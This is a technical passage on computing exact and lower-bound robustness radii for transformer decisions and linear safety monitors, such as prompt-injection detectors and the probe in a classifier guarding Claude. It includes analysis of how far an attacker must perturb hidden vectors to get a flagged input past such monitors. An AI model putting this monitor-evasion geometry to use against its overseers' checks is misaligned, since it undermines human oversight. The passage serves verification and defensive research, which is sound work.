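The constants that replaced the standard deviations in layer normalization reached about 0.303 near the model's output, so the smallest radius, 0.015, is about 5% of a typical coordinate's spread in the full model. The spread may be different in the circuit, which leaves out most contributions to the residual stream.

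These radii hold for the circuit Somani built and calibrated, but the original model can close quotations another way. When Somani removed the two attention heads selected for an earlier version of the circuit, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the listed prompts. Somani used all 1,280 to choose the program, calibrate the head and check the result, leaving none to test whether the circuit generalizes. A solver found a counterexample on a very short artificial input outside the list. Running the circuit on every prompt would have been enough to verify the discrete part of the claim, but the proof also covers the infinitely many vectors in each ball.

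The radii also cover only the choice between the two marks, and Somani does not claim that the circuit would rank the correct mark first in the full vocabulary.

### Linear monitors at any layer

Nothing in the derivation requires $r$ to be the last vector in the model. It needs only a score that is a linear function of the moving vector plus a constant. Consider a monitor that reads a hidden vector $h$ after layer 12 of a 40-layer model and raises a flag when $w^\top h + b$ exceeds a threshold $c$. The first 12 layers have already produced $h$, and the other 28 don't affect the monitor's score. The exact radius at layer 12 is

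$$\rho = \frac{|w^\top h + b - c|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this radius to analyze AEGIS, a detector of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material such as web pages or emails for a language model to read and obey. At each monitored layer, AEGIS computes a score, the dot product of the hidden vector with a unit-length direction that separates instructions from other text. Because the direction has length 1, the ℓ2 radius of an unflagged input is the threshold minus the score. With a threshold of 3.0, an input that scores 1.8 has a radius of 1.2.

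The ℓ∞ radius also depends on how evenly the direction is spread over the coordinates. For a vector of 4,096 numbers with ℓ2 length 1, the ℓ1 norm can range from 1 to 64, so the same input's ℓ∞ radius could be anywhere from 1.2 down to 0.019.

Radii at different layers are hard to compare because the residual stream tends to grow with depth. In Somani's model, the typical spread of a coordinate was about 0.031 in the early layers and about ten times that near the output. A change of 0.03 in every coordinate would therefore be drastic in the early layers but modest near the output.

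Many monitors use more than one vector. The linear probes of Kramár and colleagues average a score over all $n$ positions of a prompt. If an adversary can move the hidden vector at every position by up to $\epsilon$, the average can change by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, just as for a single vector. If the adversary can move the vector at only one position, the maximum change is $n$ times smaller and the radius is $n$ times larger, which is a factor of 1,000 for a 1,000-token prompt.

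*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that takes as input the hidden vectors of all layers, joined into one long vector. The probe is the first stage of a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score before the sigmoid is linear, so the formula gives an exact radius in the joined vector. But when this score passes the threshold, the system only sends the exchange to a second classifier, a language model, and then combines both scores. The probe's radius therefore covers only the decision to escalate, not whether the system refuses.

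Linearity can reduce accuracy. Kramár and colleagues found that simple probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. The probe they selected passes each hidden vector through a small feed-forward network and then weights the results by attention, so its score is not linear in the hidden vectors and the formula doesn't apply directly.

### When a flip takes several crossings

The minimum over competitors is exact because one competitor is enough to flip the decision. Some monitors raise a flag only when several scores cross their thresholds together. One version of AEGIS flags an input if at least $\Gamma$ of the monitored layers vote to flag it. Chen and colleagues state that the radius of the combined decision is exactly the $\Gamma$-th smallest of the single-layer radii. Their proof shows that no smaller perturbation can flip $\Gamma$ layers, but not that some perturbation of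 that size can flip $\Gamma$ layers at once.

When a flag needs two votes, the second-smallest layer radius is a valid lower bound on the true radius, but it is not exact in general. The paper's setup adds the same change $\delta$ to the hidden vector at every layer. Suppose there are two layers, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a radius of 1. The second-smallest radius is 1, but both coordinates of $\delta$ must be at least 1 to win both votes, so the true ℓ2 radius is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If the second direction were (−1, 0), no change could win both votes and the true radius would be infinite. The second-smallest radius would be exact if an adversary could choose a separate change for each layer, each subject to the same size limit.

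A solver can still compute the exact radius for a shared change by finding, for each set of $\Gamma$ layers, the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies all of their inequalities. The radius is the length of the shortest $\delta$ across all sets. Each of these problems is convex, so a locally shortest $\delta$ is also the shortest overall for that set. With three layers and two required votes, there are only three sets to try.

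By default, AEGIS doesn't count votes. It rescales each layer's score by the mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of that layer's scores on harmless text, adds up the results and compares the sum with one threshold. This is again a linear score, so the original formula applies. For a shared change, the exact ℓ2 radius is

$$\rho = \frac{|\Gamma - S|}{\left\|\sum_l w_l/\sigma_l\right\|_2}, \qquad S = \sum_l \frac{w_l^\top h_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l},$$

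where $\Gamma$ is now the threshold for the sum. The system that Chen and colleagues tested thus has a simpler exact radius than the one they analyzed. They didn't measure either on real inputs.

Their analysis also starts from a harmless input and measures its distance from a false alarm. An attacker who wants to get past the monitor starts from a flagged input. For a single linear score, the formula is the same in both directions, but it differs for a monitor that scores every token and raises a flag if any score is too high. An unflagged answer becomes flagged as soon as one token's score crosses the threshold, so its radius is the smallest of the single-token radii. If three tokens in a flagged answer score above the threshold, an attacker must bring all three below it without pushing another token above it. The largest of those three radii is therefore only a lower bound on the answer's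 radius, and computing the exact value again requires a solver.

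## What normalization before the readout does to exactness

The formula for linear readouts gives an exact radius around $r$, the vector that enters the readout. Most transformers produce $r$ by normalizing the final residual stream vector $h$. Before the learned gain is applied, normalization fixes the vector's length, at about 27.7 for a vector of 768 numbers, so a ball around $r$ consists almost entirely of vectors that the model can't produce. A ball around $h$ avoids this problem, but the logits are not linear in $h$. The formula's exactness there depends on whether the model adds any constants after the division that normalizes $h$.

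Two kinds of normalization are common: LayerNorm, and RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation. For a vector with $d$ entries, the divisors are

$$\sigma_{\mathrm{RMS}}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\|h\|_2^2}{d} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{LN}}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}{d} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}.$$

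Both methods usually multiply the result by a learned gain $g$, and some models then add a learned shift $\beta$. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes RMSNorm as now the de facto standard. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use it, while classical vision transformers keep LayerNorm.

### Division alone leaves the radius exact

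Suppose a model uses RMSNorm and has neither a shift nor a readout bias. Its logits are

$$\ell_t = \frac{(g \odot u_t)^\top h}{\sigma(h)}.$$

The divisor is positive and the same for every token, so it can't change which logit is highest. The decision is therefore the same as that of a linear readout with vectors $g \odot u_t$, and the exact radius around $h$ is

$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{w_t^\top h}{\|w_t\|_*}, \qquad w_t = g \odot (u_y - u_t).$$

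The numerator of the radius is the margin multiplied by $\sigma(h)$. For example, suppose $h = (3, 4, 0, 0)$ and there is a single competitor with $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$. The root mean square $\sigma(h)$ is 2.5, so the margin is 3/2.5 = 1.2, and the radius is 3. Doubling $h$ leaves the margin at 1.2 but doubles the radius to 6.

The small constant $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ doesn't affect this result, because it only changes the divisor. A perturbation can still change the model's confidence through the divisor. Xu (2026) notes in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that recomputing the divisor after a perturbation acts like a change of softmax temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even but keeps their order.

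*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an open language model of this kind, with RMSNorm and no bias terms anywhere. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) says that Llama 4 and Qwen3 use RMSNorm and that RMSNorm often has no bias.

LayerNorm without a shift or bias needs one more step. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be moved from $h$ to the readout vectors. The formula is exact again if $w_t$ is $g \odot (u_y - u_t)$ minus the mean of that vector's entries. This applies to the first OLMo model, described in *OLMo* (2024), because its LayerNorm has no gain or shift and the model has no biases.

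Leaving out the centring can produce a false certificate. In the example, centring turns $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ into $(0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25)$, which has an ℓ1 norm of 1.5. The numerator is 1.25, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is about 0.83. Dividing by the uncentred vector's ℓ1 norm of 1 would give 1.25, which is too large, because lowering the first coordinate by 0.83 and raising the other three by 0.83 already brings the first coordinate down to the mean, where the two classes tie. In ℓ2, the same mistake can only make the radius too small, because centring never lengthens a vector in that norm.

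### A constant makes the boundary curved

GPT-2's LayerNorm has a shift. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) describes ModernBERT, a successor to BERT, which has no shifts in its LayerNorms but keeps a bias in its last linear layer. In both models, the margin over a competitor contains a constant that the model doesn't divide by $\sigma(h)$:

$$m_t(h) = \frac{w_t^\top h}{\sigma(h)} + k_t, \qquad k_t = (b_y - b_t) + (u_y - u_t)^\top \beta.$$

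Multiplying by the positive number $\sigma(h)$ gives a function with the same sign as the margin:

$$F_t(h) = w_t^\top h + k_t\,\sigma(h).$$

The tie between $y$ and $t$ is now the surface $F_t = 0$. It is flat only if $k_t = 0$.

If a monitor compares a linear score of a normalized vector with a threshold, the threshold adds a constant, as a bias would. The boundary is then curved even if the model uses RMSNorm and has no biases, unless the constants cancel. The same is true of a filter with two logits and a probability threshold other than 0.5.

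In ℓ2 there is a closed form if $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is zero. The surface is then a circular cone around the direction $w_t$. Let $c$ be the vector $h$ for RMSNorm, or $h$ minus its mean for LayerNorm. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $c$ and $w_t$, and $\theta$ the angle between the cone's surface and $w_t$:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{w_t^\top c}{\|w_t\|_2\|c\|_2}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{-k_t}{\sqrt{d}\,\|w_t\|_2}.$$

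The distance to the tie is $\|c\|_2 \sin(\theta - \varphi)$, or $\|c\|_2$ if the angles differ by more than 90 degrees, because the tip of the cone is then the nearest point. If $k_t$ exceeds $\sqrt{d}\,\|w_t\|_2$, the competitor can never win, because a normalized vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$ and its dot product with $w_t$ therefore cannot reach $k_t$. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$, an exact ℓ2 radius for GPT-2's own readout thus needs only two angles per token.

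That effect is tiny in practice. In the models that *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examines, a constant of $10^{-6}$ changes RMSNorm's output by less than one part in $10^9$. A strict proof still has to include the constant, which rounds off the tip of the cone.

### Exact distances and a lower bound

The divisor $\sigma(h)$ is a convex function of $h$, even with $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$ included. This means its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. This convexity determines which distances a program can compute exactly.

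If $k_t$ is positive, the constant favors the chosen class and $F_t$ is convex. The set of vectors at which the competitor ties or wins is then convex too. Finding the nearest point of this set is a convex problem in any of the three norms, so a solver can compute the distance.

If $k_t$ is negative, the set at which the chosen class wins is convex instead, and $h$ lies inside it. Finding the nearest point outside a convex set is not a convex problem in general, because each part of the boundary may have its own locally nearest point. In ℓ2, however, the problem has only one quadratic constraint. The nearest tie is also the nearest vector $h'$ that satisfies

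$$q(h') = (w_t^\top h')^2 - k_t^2\,\sigma(h')^2 \le 0.$$

Squaring leaves out some vectors at which the competitor wins by a large margin, but any path from $h$ to them first passes through vectors that satisfy the inequality.

A theorem known as the S-lemma covers problems of this form. *Joint-range convexity for a pair of inhomogeneous quadratic functions* (2015) proves a version of it for one quadratic function and one quadratic constraint, under a mild condition that holds here because some vectors satisfy the inequality strictly. Every vector with $q(h') \le 0$ is at least $\rho$ away from $h$ exactly when there is a number $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

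$$\|h' - h\|_2^2 - \rho^2 + \lambda\, q(h') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } h'.$$

The left side is a single quadratic function, and standard linear algebra can check that it is never negative, so $\lambda$ is a proof of the radius. With several quadratic constraints, the equivalence needs further conditions, which *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (2026) studies. A verifier can avoid needing these conditions by treating one competitor at a time and taking the smallest distance.

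When $k_t$ is negative, $F_t$ is concave. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have flat sides, so the minimum of $F_t$ over either one is at a corner. A program can check the $2d$ corners of the ℓ1 ball one by one, but the ℓ∞ ball has $2^d$ corners, too many to enumerate at $d = 768$.

A lower bound is still easy to get. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give the gradient of LayerNorm's divisor as $(h - \bar h)/(d\,\sigma(h))$. Its length is at most $1/\sqrt d$, and the same limit holds for RMSNorm. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ therefore changes $\sigma$ by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is $1/\sqrt d$ in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Combining this with the worst case for the linear term gives

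$$\text{distance to the tie with } t \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma(h)\, m_t(h)}{\|w_t\|_* + |k_t|\, L}.$$

The bound is close to the true distance when $|k_t|L$ is small compared with the dual norm, and exact when $k_t = 0$. The radius over all competitors is exact if the smallest value comes from a competitor whose distance is exact, even if some of the other distances are only lower bounds.

The table uses the earlier RMSNorm example, $h = (3, 4, 0, 0)$ and $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, with an added constant of −0.56 or 0.56 and without $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}$. The "frozen divisor" column keeps $\sigma$ at its starting value of 2.5.

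| Constant | Margin | Exact ℓ1 | Exact ℓ2 | Exact ℓ∞ | ℓ2 lower bound | ℓ2 with frozen divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.56 | 0.64 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.56 | 1.76 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 3.44 | 4.40 |

With a constant of 0.56, freezing the divisor gives a radius of 4.40, but the margin reaches zero at distance 4. The move $(-3.84, -1.12, 0, 0)$ leads to $(-0.84, 2.88, 0, 0)$, where the root mean square is 1.5 and the margin is −0.84/1.5 + 0.56 = 0. The shorter vector has a smaller divisor, which magnifies the negative score but not the constant.

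Interpretability researchers often freeze the normalization divisor to make a model's last step linear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small by removing one attention head's output at a time. The frozen estimate of the effect on the correct token's logit was off by 49% of the average effect. Removing a head is a much larger change than most certified perturbations, but freezing is still an approximation, and a certificate can't rely on it without a bound on the error.

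### BandNorm and the branch certificate

Somani's verifier uses linear arithmetic, which can't express square roots or division by a variable. Before removing normalization from the quote-closing model, Somani tried a piecewise-linear replacement called Signed L1 BandNorm. It subtracts the mean, separates the positive entries from the negative ones, and either lowers each group's total magnitude with a projection or raises it with a bounded lift. It then recombines the groups, subtracts the mean again, and applies a gain and a shift.

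Which linear piece applies depends on the input, for example on which entries are positive after centring. Somani calls each such choice a branch. The verifier's proof has two steps:

1. It tries to prove that every vector in the perturbation set follows the same branch as the starting vector.
2. If this succeeds, the readout is linear over the whole set, and the verifier checks that no flip is possible.

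If the first step fails, the verifier returns "unknown" without reaching the second.

Somani tested this on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had learned two tasks, choosing a closing quotation mark and choosing a closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. The first trained model passed for both tasks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 around $h$. When a second model was retrained with the same intended architecture, the first step failed on 64 of the 128 inputs in each task at radii of 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, so the verifier returned "unknown" every time. Somani found no perturbation that changed a decision. A model retrained without normalization passed at all four radii.

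Crossing into another branch doesn't by itself change the decision, because BandNorm is continuous where branches meet. Suppose the margin is $2 + x$ when $x$ is positive and $2 + 3x$ when it is negative. A perturbation of up to 0.001 around $x = 0.0005$ can cross from one branch to the other, but the margin never falls below 1.9985. The branch certificate fails here even though the decision is far from changing. Shrinking the radius helps only once the ball no longer touches a branch boundary, and half the inputs in the retrained model were within 0.001 of one.

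A verifier that checked both pieces would certify the toy example, so the "unknown" results depend on the proof method as well as the model. They also don't prove that the retrained model was robust. The exact half suggested to Somani that whole classes of inputs were near a boundary, but this observation came from one training run.

BandNorm also made the proofs larger. For a quote-closing circuit with five edges, the verifier needed about 113,000 logical statements per edge with BandNorm and 66,000 without normalization. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, BandNorm raised the cross-entropy loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token) from 3.134 to 3.318.

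### Removing normalization and what it costs

Removing LayerNorm from a trained model means replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number. Each LayerNorm is then linear apart from its shift and can be merged into the neighboring weights. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that this works for GPT-2 small if training continues while the LayerNorms are removed one at a time. Removing many at once caused a jump in loss from which the model never fully recovered.

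Somani applied the method to the GPT-2-scale model that the quote circuit was based on, replacing all 25 LayerNorms with fixed maps over 5,000 training steps. The loss rose from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This increase of 0.0087 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 0.9%. The damage is much smaller than BandNorm's, but the result comes from a single run, and the extra training may have offset some of the damage.

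Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. Their comparison models kept LayerNorm and received the same amount of extra training. Kanavalau and colleagues later phased out all the normalization steps together, and also tested keeping only the final one. The table gives losses on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for the extra training.

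| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | Only the final one kept, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0685 | 3.0584 |
| Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7715 | 2.7550 |
| Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6230 | 2.6277 |
| XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5305 | 2.5144 |

The average loss can hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had a mean loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so very few sequences caused the difference, which the researchers attribute to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. When they left out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the mean fell to 2.40.

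Removing the final normalization in particular is known to risk making the model overconfident. With it, lengthening $h$ has almost no effect on the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues show that without it, training can lower the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly just by lengthening $h$, which inflates every logit. They had to add a penalty that keeps the length near a fixed target.

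Removing the final normalization often does little to make radii around $h$ exact. If the model has no shift or bias, the radius is exact even with the normalization, and with a shift the ℓ2 radius can still be computed. Removal makes the ℓ∞ radius exact for models with a shift, but the certificate then applies to the edited model. The other 24 LayerNorms in GPT-2 small don't affect a perturbation of $h$, because the model has already applied them, but they matter when the perturbation starts at an earlier layer.

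## Radii at intermediate layers

A perturbation of the last residual stream vector passes through at most one normalization step and a linear map before it reaches the logits. A perturbation at a middle layer also passes through every later attention head and feed-forward layer. The robustness radius at that layer is still well defined, but verifiers can rarely compute it exactly, and converting it into a radius around the input requires a further argument.

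### The radius at layer k

Cut the model after layer $k$. The layers before the cut turn an input $x$ into residual stream vectors $h = \Phi_k(x)$, one for each position. The rest of the network turns these vectors into a decision $G_k(h)$, so $f(x) = G_k(\Phi_k(x))$. The true radius at layer $k$ is the distance from $h$ to the nearest vectors that lead to a different decision:

$$r_k^*(h) = \inf\{\, \|\Delta\| : G_k(h + \Delta) \neq G_k(h) \,\}.$$

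A cut before the first layer gives the radius around the embeddings, and a cut after the last layer gives the radius around the final residual stream vector.

The size of $\Delta$ depends on the norm and on which positions may move. Suppose a margin of 2.1 is linear in the vectors at three positions, and moving the first, second or third vector by an ℓ2 distance of 1 lowers the margin by up to 3, 6 or 2, respectively.

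| What may move | Largest fall per unit | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| First position only | 3 | 0.70 |
| Second position only | 6 | 0.35 |
| All three, with a limit on the ℓ2 length of the joined vector | 7 | 0.30 |
| All three, each by the full amount | 11 | 0.19 |

The 7 is the square root of 9 + 36 + 4, and the 11 is the sum of the three rates.

Papers differ in which positions they allow to change. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets every position change at once, just after the embedding. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) usually perturbs only the last position, at an early layer. A radius for one position doesn't cover changes at other positions, because later attention layers mix the positions. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) measured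 this effect in ELF, a language model that first generates a vector for every position and then runs a whole network to turn the vectors into tokens. Du and Ma kept eight vectors in each text fixed and perturbed the others. At one perturbation strength, between 1.07% and 2.44% of the tokens at the fixed positions changed, depending on the version of the model.

Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. A radius of 0.3 is 3% of a vector of length 10 but only 0.3% of a vector of length 100, so $\rho/\|h\|$ is better for comparing layers than $\rho$ alone. At the embedding layer, a radius can also be compared with the distance to other tokens, which isn't possible at deeper layers because they have no table of token vectors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate that their ℓ∞ radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest token.

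To avoid changing the length of $h$, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate it through an angle $\alpha$. The rotated vector is $2\|h\|_2\sin(\alpha/2)$ away from $h$, so a certified ℓ2 radius of half the length of $h$ would cover every rotation of up to about 29 degrees. A guarantee for rotations would not cover the whole ball, which also contains longer and shorter vectors. In models that normalize each layer's input, lengthening $h$ leaves the next layer's output almost unchanged but makes that output a smaller part of their sum, which can change the decision.

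In the same experiments, moves in the most responsive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as moves in the least responsive ones. Directions that separate two sets of prompts, such as sentences with "he" and the same sentences with "she", had more effect than random ones. The most sensitive direction determines the true radius, so testing random directions can make a model look far more robust than it is.

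### Why the radius is rarely exact

With a linear readout, the region of vectors that lead to one decision has flat faces. The later layers bend these faces and break them up. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that on a straight path between two prompts' residual stream vectors, taken after the first layer, the output typically stays almost constant, changes sharply once, and then stays almost constant again. Along the way, hundreds or thousands of gates in the feed-forward layers change sign. A verifier that treats each combination of gate settings as a separate case may therefore check a great many cases with the same decision.

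Most verifiers compute a lower bound instead. One way is to split the margin into a linear part and a remainder:

$$m(h + \Delta) = m(h) + \nabla m(h)^\top \Delta + R(\Delta).$$

The dual norm gives the worst case of the linear part, and the proof depends on a bound for $R$ over the whole ball. Write $m$ for $m(h)$ and $g$ for the ℓ2 length of the gradient at $h$. If the gradient changes by at most $C$ per unit of ℓ2 distance, then $|R(\Delta)| \le C\|\Delta\|_2^2/2$, and the margin stays positive within

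$$\rho = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Cm}}{C}.$$

The bound $C$ must hold throughout the ball of radius $\rho$. The decision's radius is the smallest of the radii for the competing classes.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues use a linear part plus a remainder to carry a set of perturbed embeddings up to a later layer. They derive a formula that bounds the remainder, but most of their results for several layers use an estimate instead. They measure the remainder at sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2. They describe the resulting certificates as sound and report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks. But sampling doesn't check the rest of the ball, so these results are proofs only if the true remainder is no larger than the enlarged estimate. Using the formula would be rigorous but would give a much looser bound. On a small four-layer transformer,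 the formula's bound was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

### From layer k back to the input

A certified radius at layer $k$ gives one at the input if the layers before the cut can't stretch distances too much. Suppose that for every input change $\delta$ of size at most $R$,

$$\|\Phi_k(x + \delta) - \Phi_k(x)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|,$$

and that $\rho$ is a certified radius at layer $k$. An input change smaller than $\rho/L$ then moves the hidden vectors by less than $\rho$, which is too little to change the decision. The true radius at the input is therefore at least

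$$\min\left(R, \frac{\rho}{L}\right).$$

For example, if the layer-$k$ radius is 0.3 and $L = 6$, an input change of less than 0.05 moves the hidden vectors by less than 0.3, so 0.05 is a certified radius at the input. This requires the factor of 6 to hold for input changes up to 0.05. If it were known to hold only up to 0.02, the certified radius would be 0.02.

The layer-$k$ radius must also cover every position that the input change can affect. In a left-to-right model, changing the fourth word can alter the hidden vectors at the fourth position and all later ones. A layer-$k$ radius for the last position alone is enough only if no attention layer comes after the cut.

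The rule can be very loose, because the direction that the early layers stretch most may have little effect on the decision. Suppose these layers multiply the first coordinate by 6 and the second by 0.1, and the decision flips once the second hidden coordinate has fallen by 0.3. The layer-$k$ radius is 0.3 and $L$ is 6, so the rule again certifies a radius of 0.05. But the second input coordinate would have to fall by 3 to flip the decision, so the true radius is 3, which is 60 times the certified one.

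A deeper cut leaves the verifier fewer layers to analyze, but the perturbation passes through more layers that can stretch it before it reaches the cut. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked small perturbations of one token through a language model and found that they grew rapidly in the first few layers, held their size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. This suggests that most of the stretching happens early. But the measurements cover only a sample of perturbations, and $L$ has to bound the stretching of every perturbation in the ball. Proving a value of $L$ for attention requires Lipschitz analysis.

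### Hidden vectors that no input produces

A flip at layer $k$ doesn't establish that a flip exists near the input. In the example with factors of 6 and 0.1, some hidden vectors slightly more than 0.3 away lead to a different decision, but no input within distance 3 produces them. The set of allowed inputs determines how many of the hidden vectors in a ball are reachable.

Almost none of the hidden vectors within a given radius at an intermediate layer can be produced by a text prompt, because there are only countably many prompts and the space of vectors is continuous. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) study steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. For models with randomly initialized weights and a finite amount of training, they prove that a steered vector almost surely matches no prompt's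 vector exactly. Someone could choose the steering vector to force a match at one position, but the vectors at the next position would then almost surely differ.

They conclude that successfully steering a model doesn't by itself show that a prompt could make it behave the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt either, because it concerns only exact matches. Unless a steered vector lies exactly on a decision boundary, every vector close enough to it leads to the same decision. A prompt whose hidden vectors come that close at every position that matters would therefore cause the same change of decision.

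Perturbations of embeddings reach more of the hidden space. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, one word's embedding has 768 coordinates, while a 20-token sentence has 15,360 hidden coordinates at each layer. If only that word's embedding can move, the reachable vectors still form a surface with zero volume in the ball.

In many transformers, every hidden vector is reachable if all the embeddings can move without limit. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for layers that normalize their input, apply a continuous function $F$ and add the result to the original vector, giving $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The proof is short if the normalization includes the usual small constant in its divisor. Normalized vectors have bounded length, so $F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is never longer than some number $B$. For any target $y$, the map from $x$ to $y - F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$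 therefore sends the ball of radius $B$ around $y$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map has a fixed point $x$ in that ball. This point satisfies $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x)) = y$, so the layer maps it to $y$.

The input that produces a given hidden vector exists, but it may be far from the original input and match no text. A claim that a hidden vector is unreachable must therefore specify which inputs count and how far they may be from the original. If someone can edit the hidden vectors directly, for instance by steering, the layer-$k$ radius applies without these conditions.

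The distance from $h$ to the decision boundary can be misleading even when changes to the input are random. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that noise that averages to zero at the input need not do so at a hidden layer. If a ReLU's input is 0 and the added noise is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the output is 1 or 0, so its average rises from 0 to 0.5. Noise can therefore shift the average hidden vector toward the boundary or away from it. The transfer rule accounts for such shifts because $L$ bounds the whole movement of $h$.

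### Dividing the margin by the gradient

The usual shortcut is to divide the margin at $h$ by the dual norm of its gradient at $h$, which avoids the work of proving a bound on the remainder or on $L$. If the margin is curved, the result is only an estimate of the radius, because the gradient may be larger a short distance away.

Du and Ma illustrate a related danger with the function $q(x) = 1 + x - 100x^2$. At $x = 0$ the margin and the slope are both 1, so the shortcut of dividing the margin by the slope gives a radius of 1. This is more than ten times too large, because $q$ reaches zero at about $x = -0.095$. Within 0.01 of the starting point, the slope never exceeds 3. Dividing the margin by 3 gives a radius of 0.33, which is also wrong because the slope bound certifies nothing beyond 0.01. For example, $q(0.2) = -2.8$.

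Two sound methods give much smaller radii. Dividing the margin by the largest slope in a surrounding ball, as Hein and Andriushchenko do, certifies a radius of 0.068 with the best choice of ball. The curvature-bound formula with $C = 200$ gives the true radius, 0.095, because $q$ is quadratic.

Du and Ma tested whether the shortcut also fails on a real network by applying it to the vectors that ELF turns into tokens. For each token, they computed the margin over each of the two strongest rivals, divided each margin by the length of its gradient, and took the smaller result as the radius. They then moved the vectors in the direction that favored the top rival. Of 198 perturbations smaller than the computed radius, 27 changed the token. Many of the perturbations came from the same texts, so these counts don't give a reliable failure rate, but a single change below the radius shows that the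 radius is not a certificate.

The computed radius can still help predict flips. Du and Ma measured how often a score rates a perturbation that flipped a token as riskier than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. In nine groups of gradient-direction tests, a score that compared the perturbation's size with the radius reached 0.806 to 1.000, compared with 0.423 to 0.859 for the margin alone. Some of that advantage comes from using the perturbation's size, which the margin alone ignores. The improvement over a score that divided the size by the margin was only 0.004 to 0.075, and it was within the statistical uncertainty in four of the nine groups. For random directions, the gradient gave no consistent advantage.

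### A last-layer radius for reward models

A radius can be a valid certificate for one set of changes and only a predictor for another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. For each prompt, the language model writes several answers. An answer's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative, so the decision here is the sign of the advantage.

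The score is $w^\top h_j + b$, where $h_j$ is the answer's last hidden vector. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues keep the hidden vectors fixed and perturb the weights $w$. If $\bar h$ is the average of the group's hidden vectors, the exact ℓ2 radius is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|_2}.$$

This is the formula for a linear readout with the weights and the hidden vector swapped, so it measures a distance between weights.

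For changes to the hidden vectors, the radius $|A_j|/\|w\|_2$ is a safe lower bound if only $h_j$ moves. If the vectors for all eight answers in a group can each move by the full amount, the other seven can shift the average in the opposite direction, and the sign of $A_j$ can flip at 4/7 of that radius.

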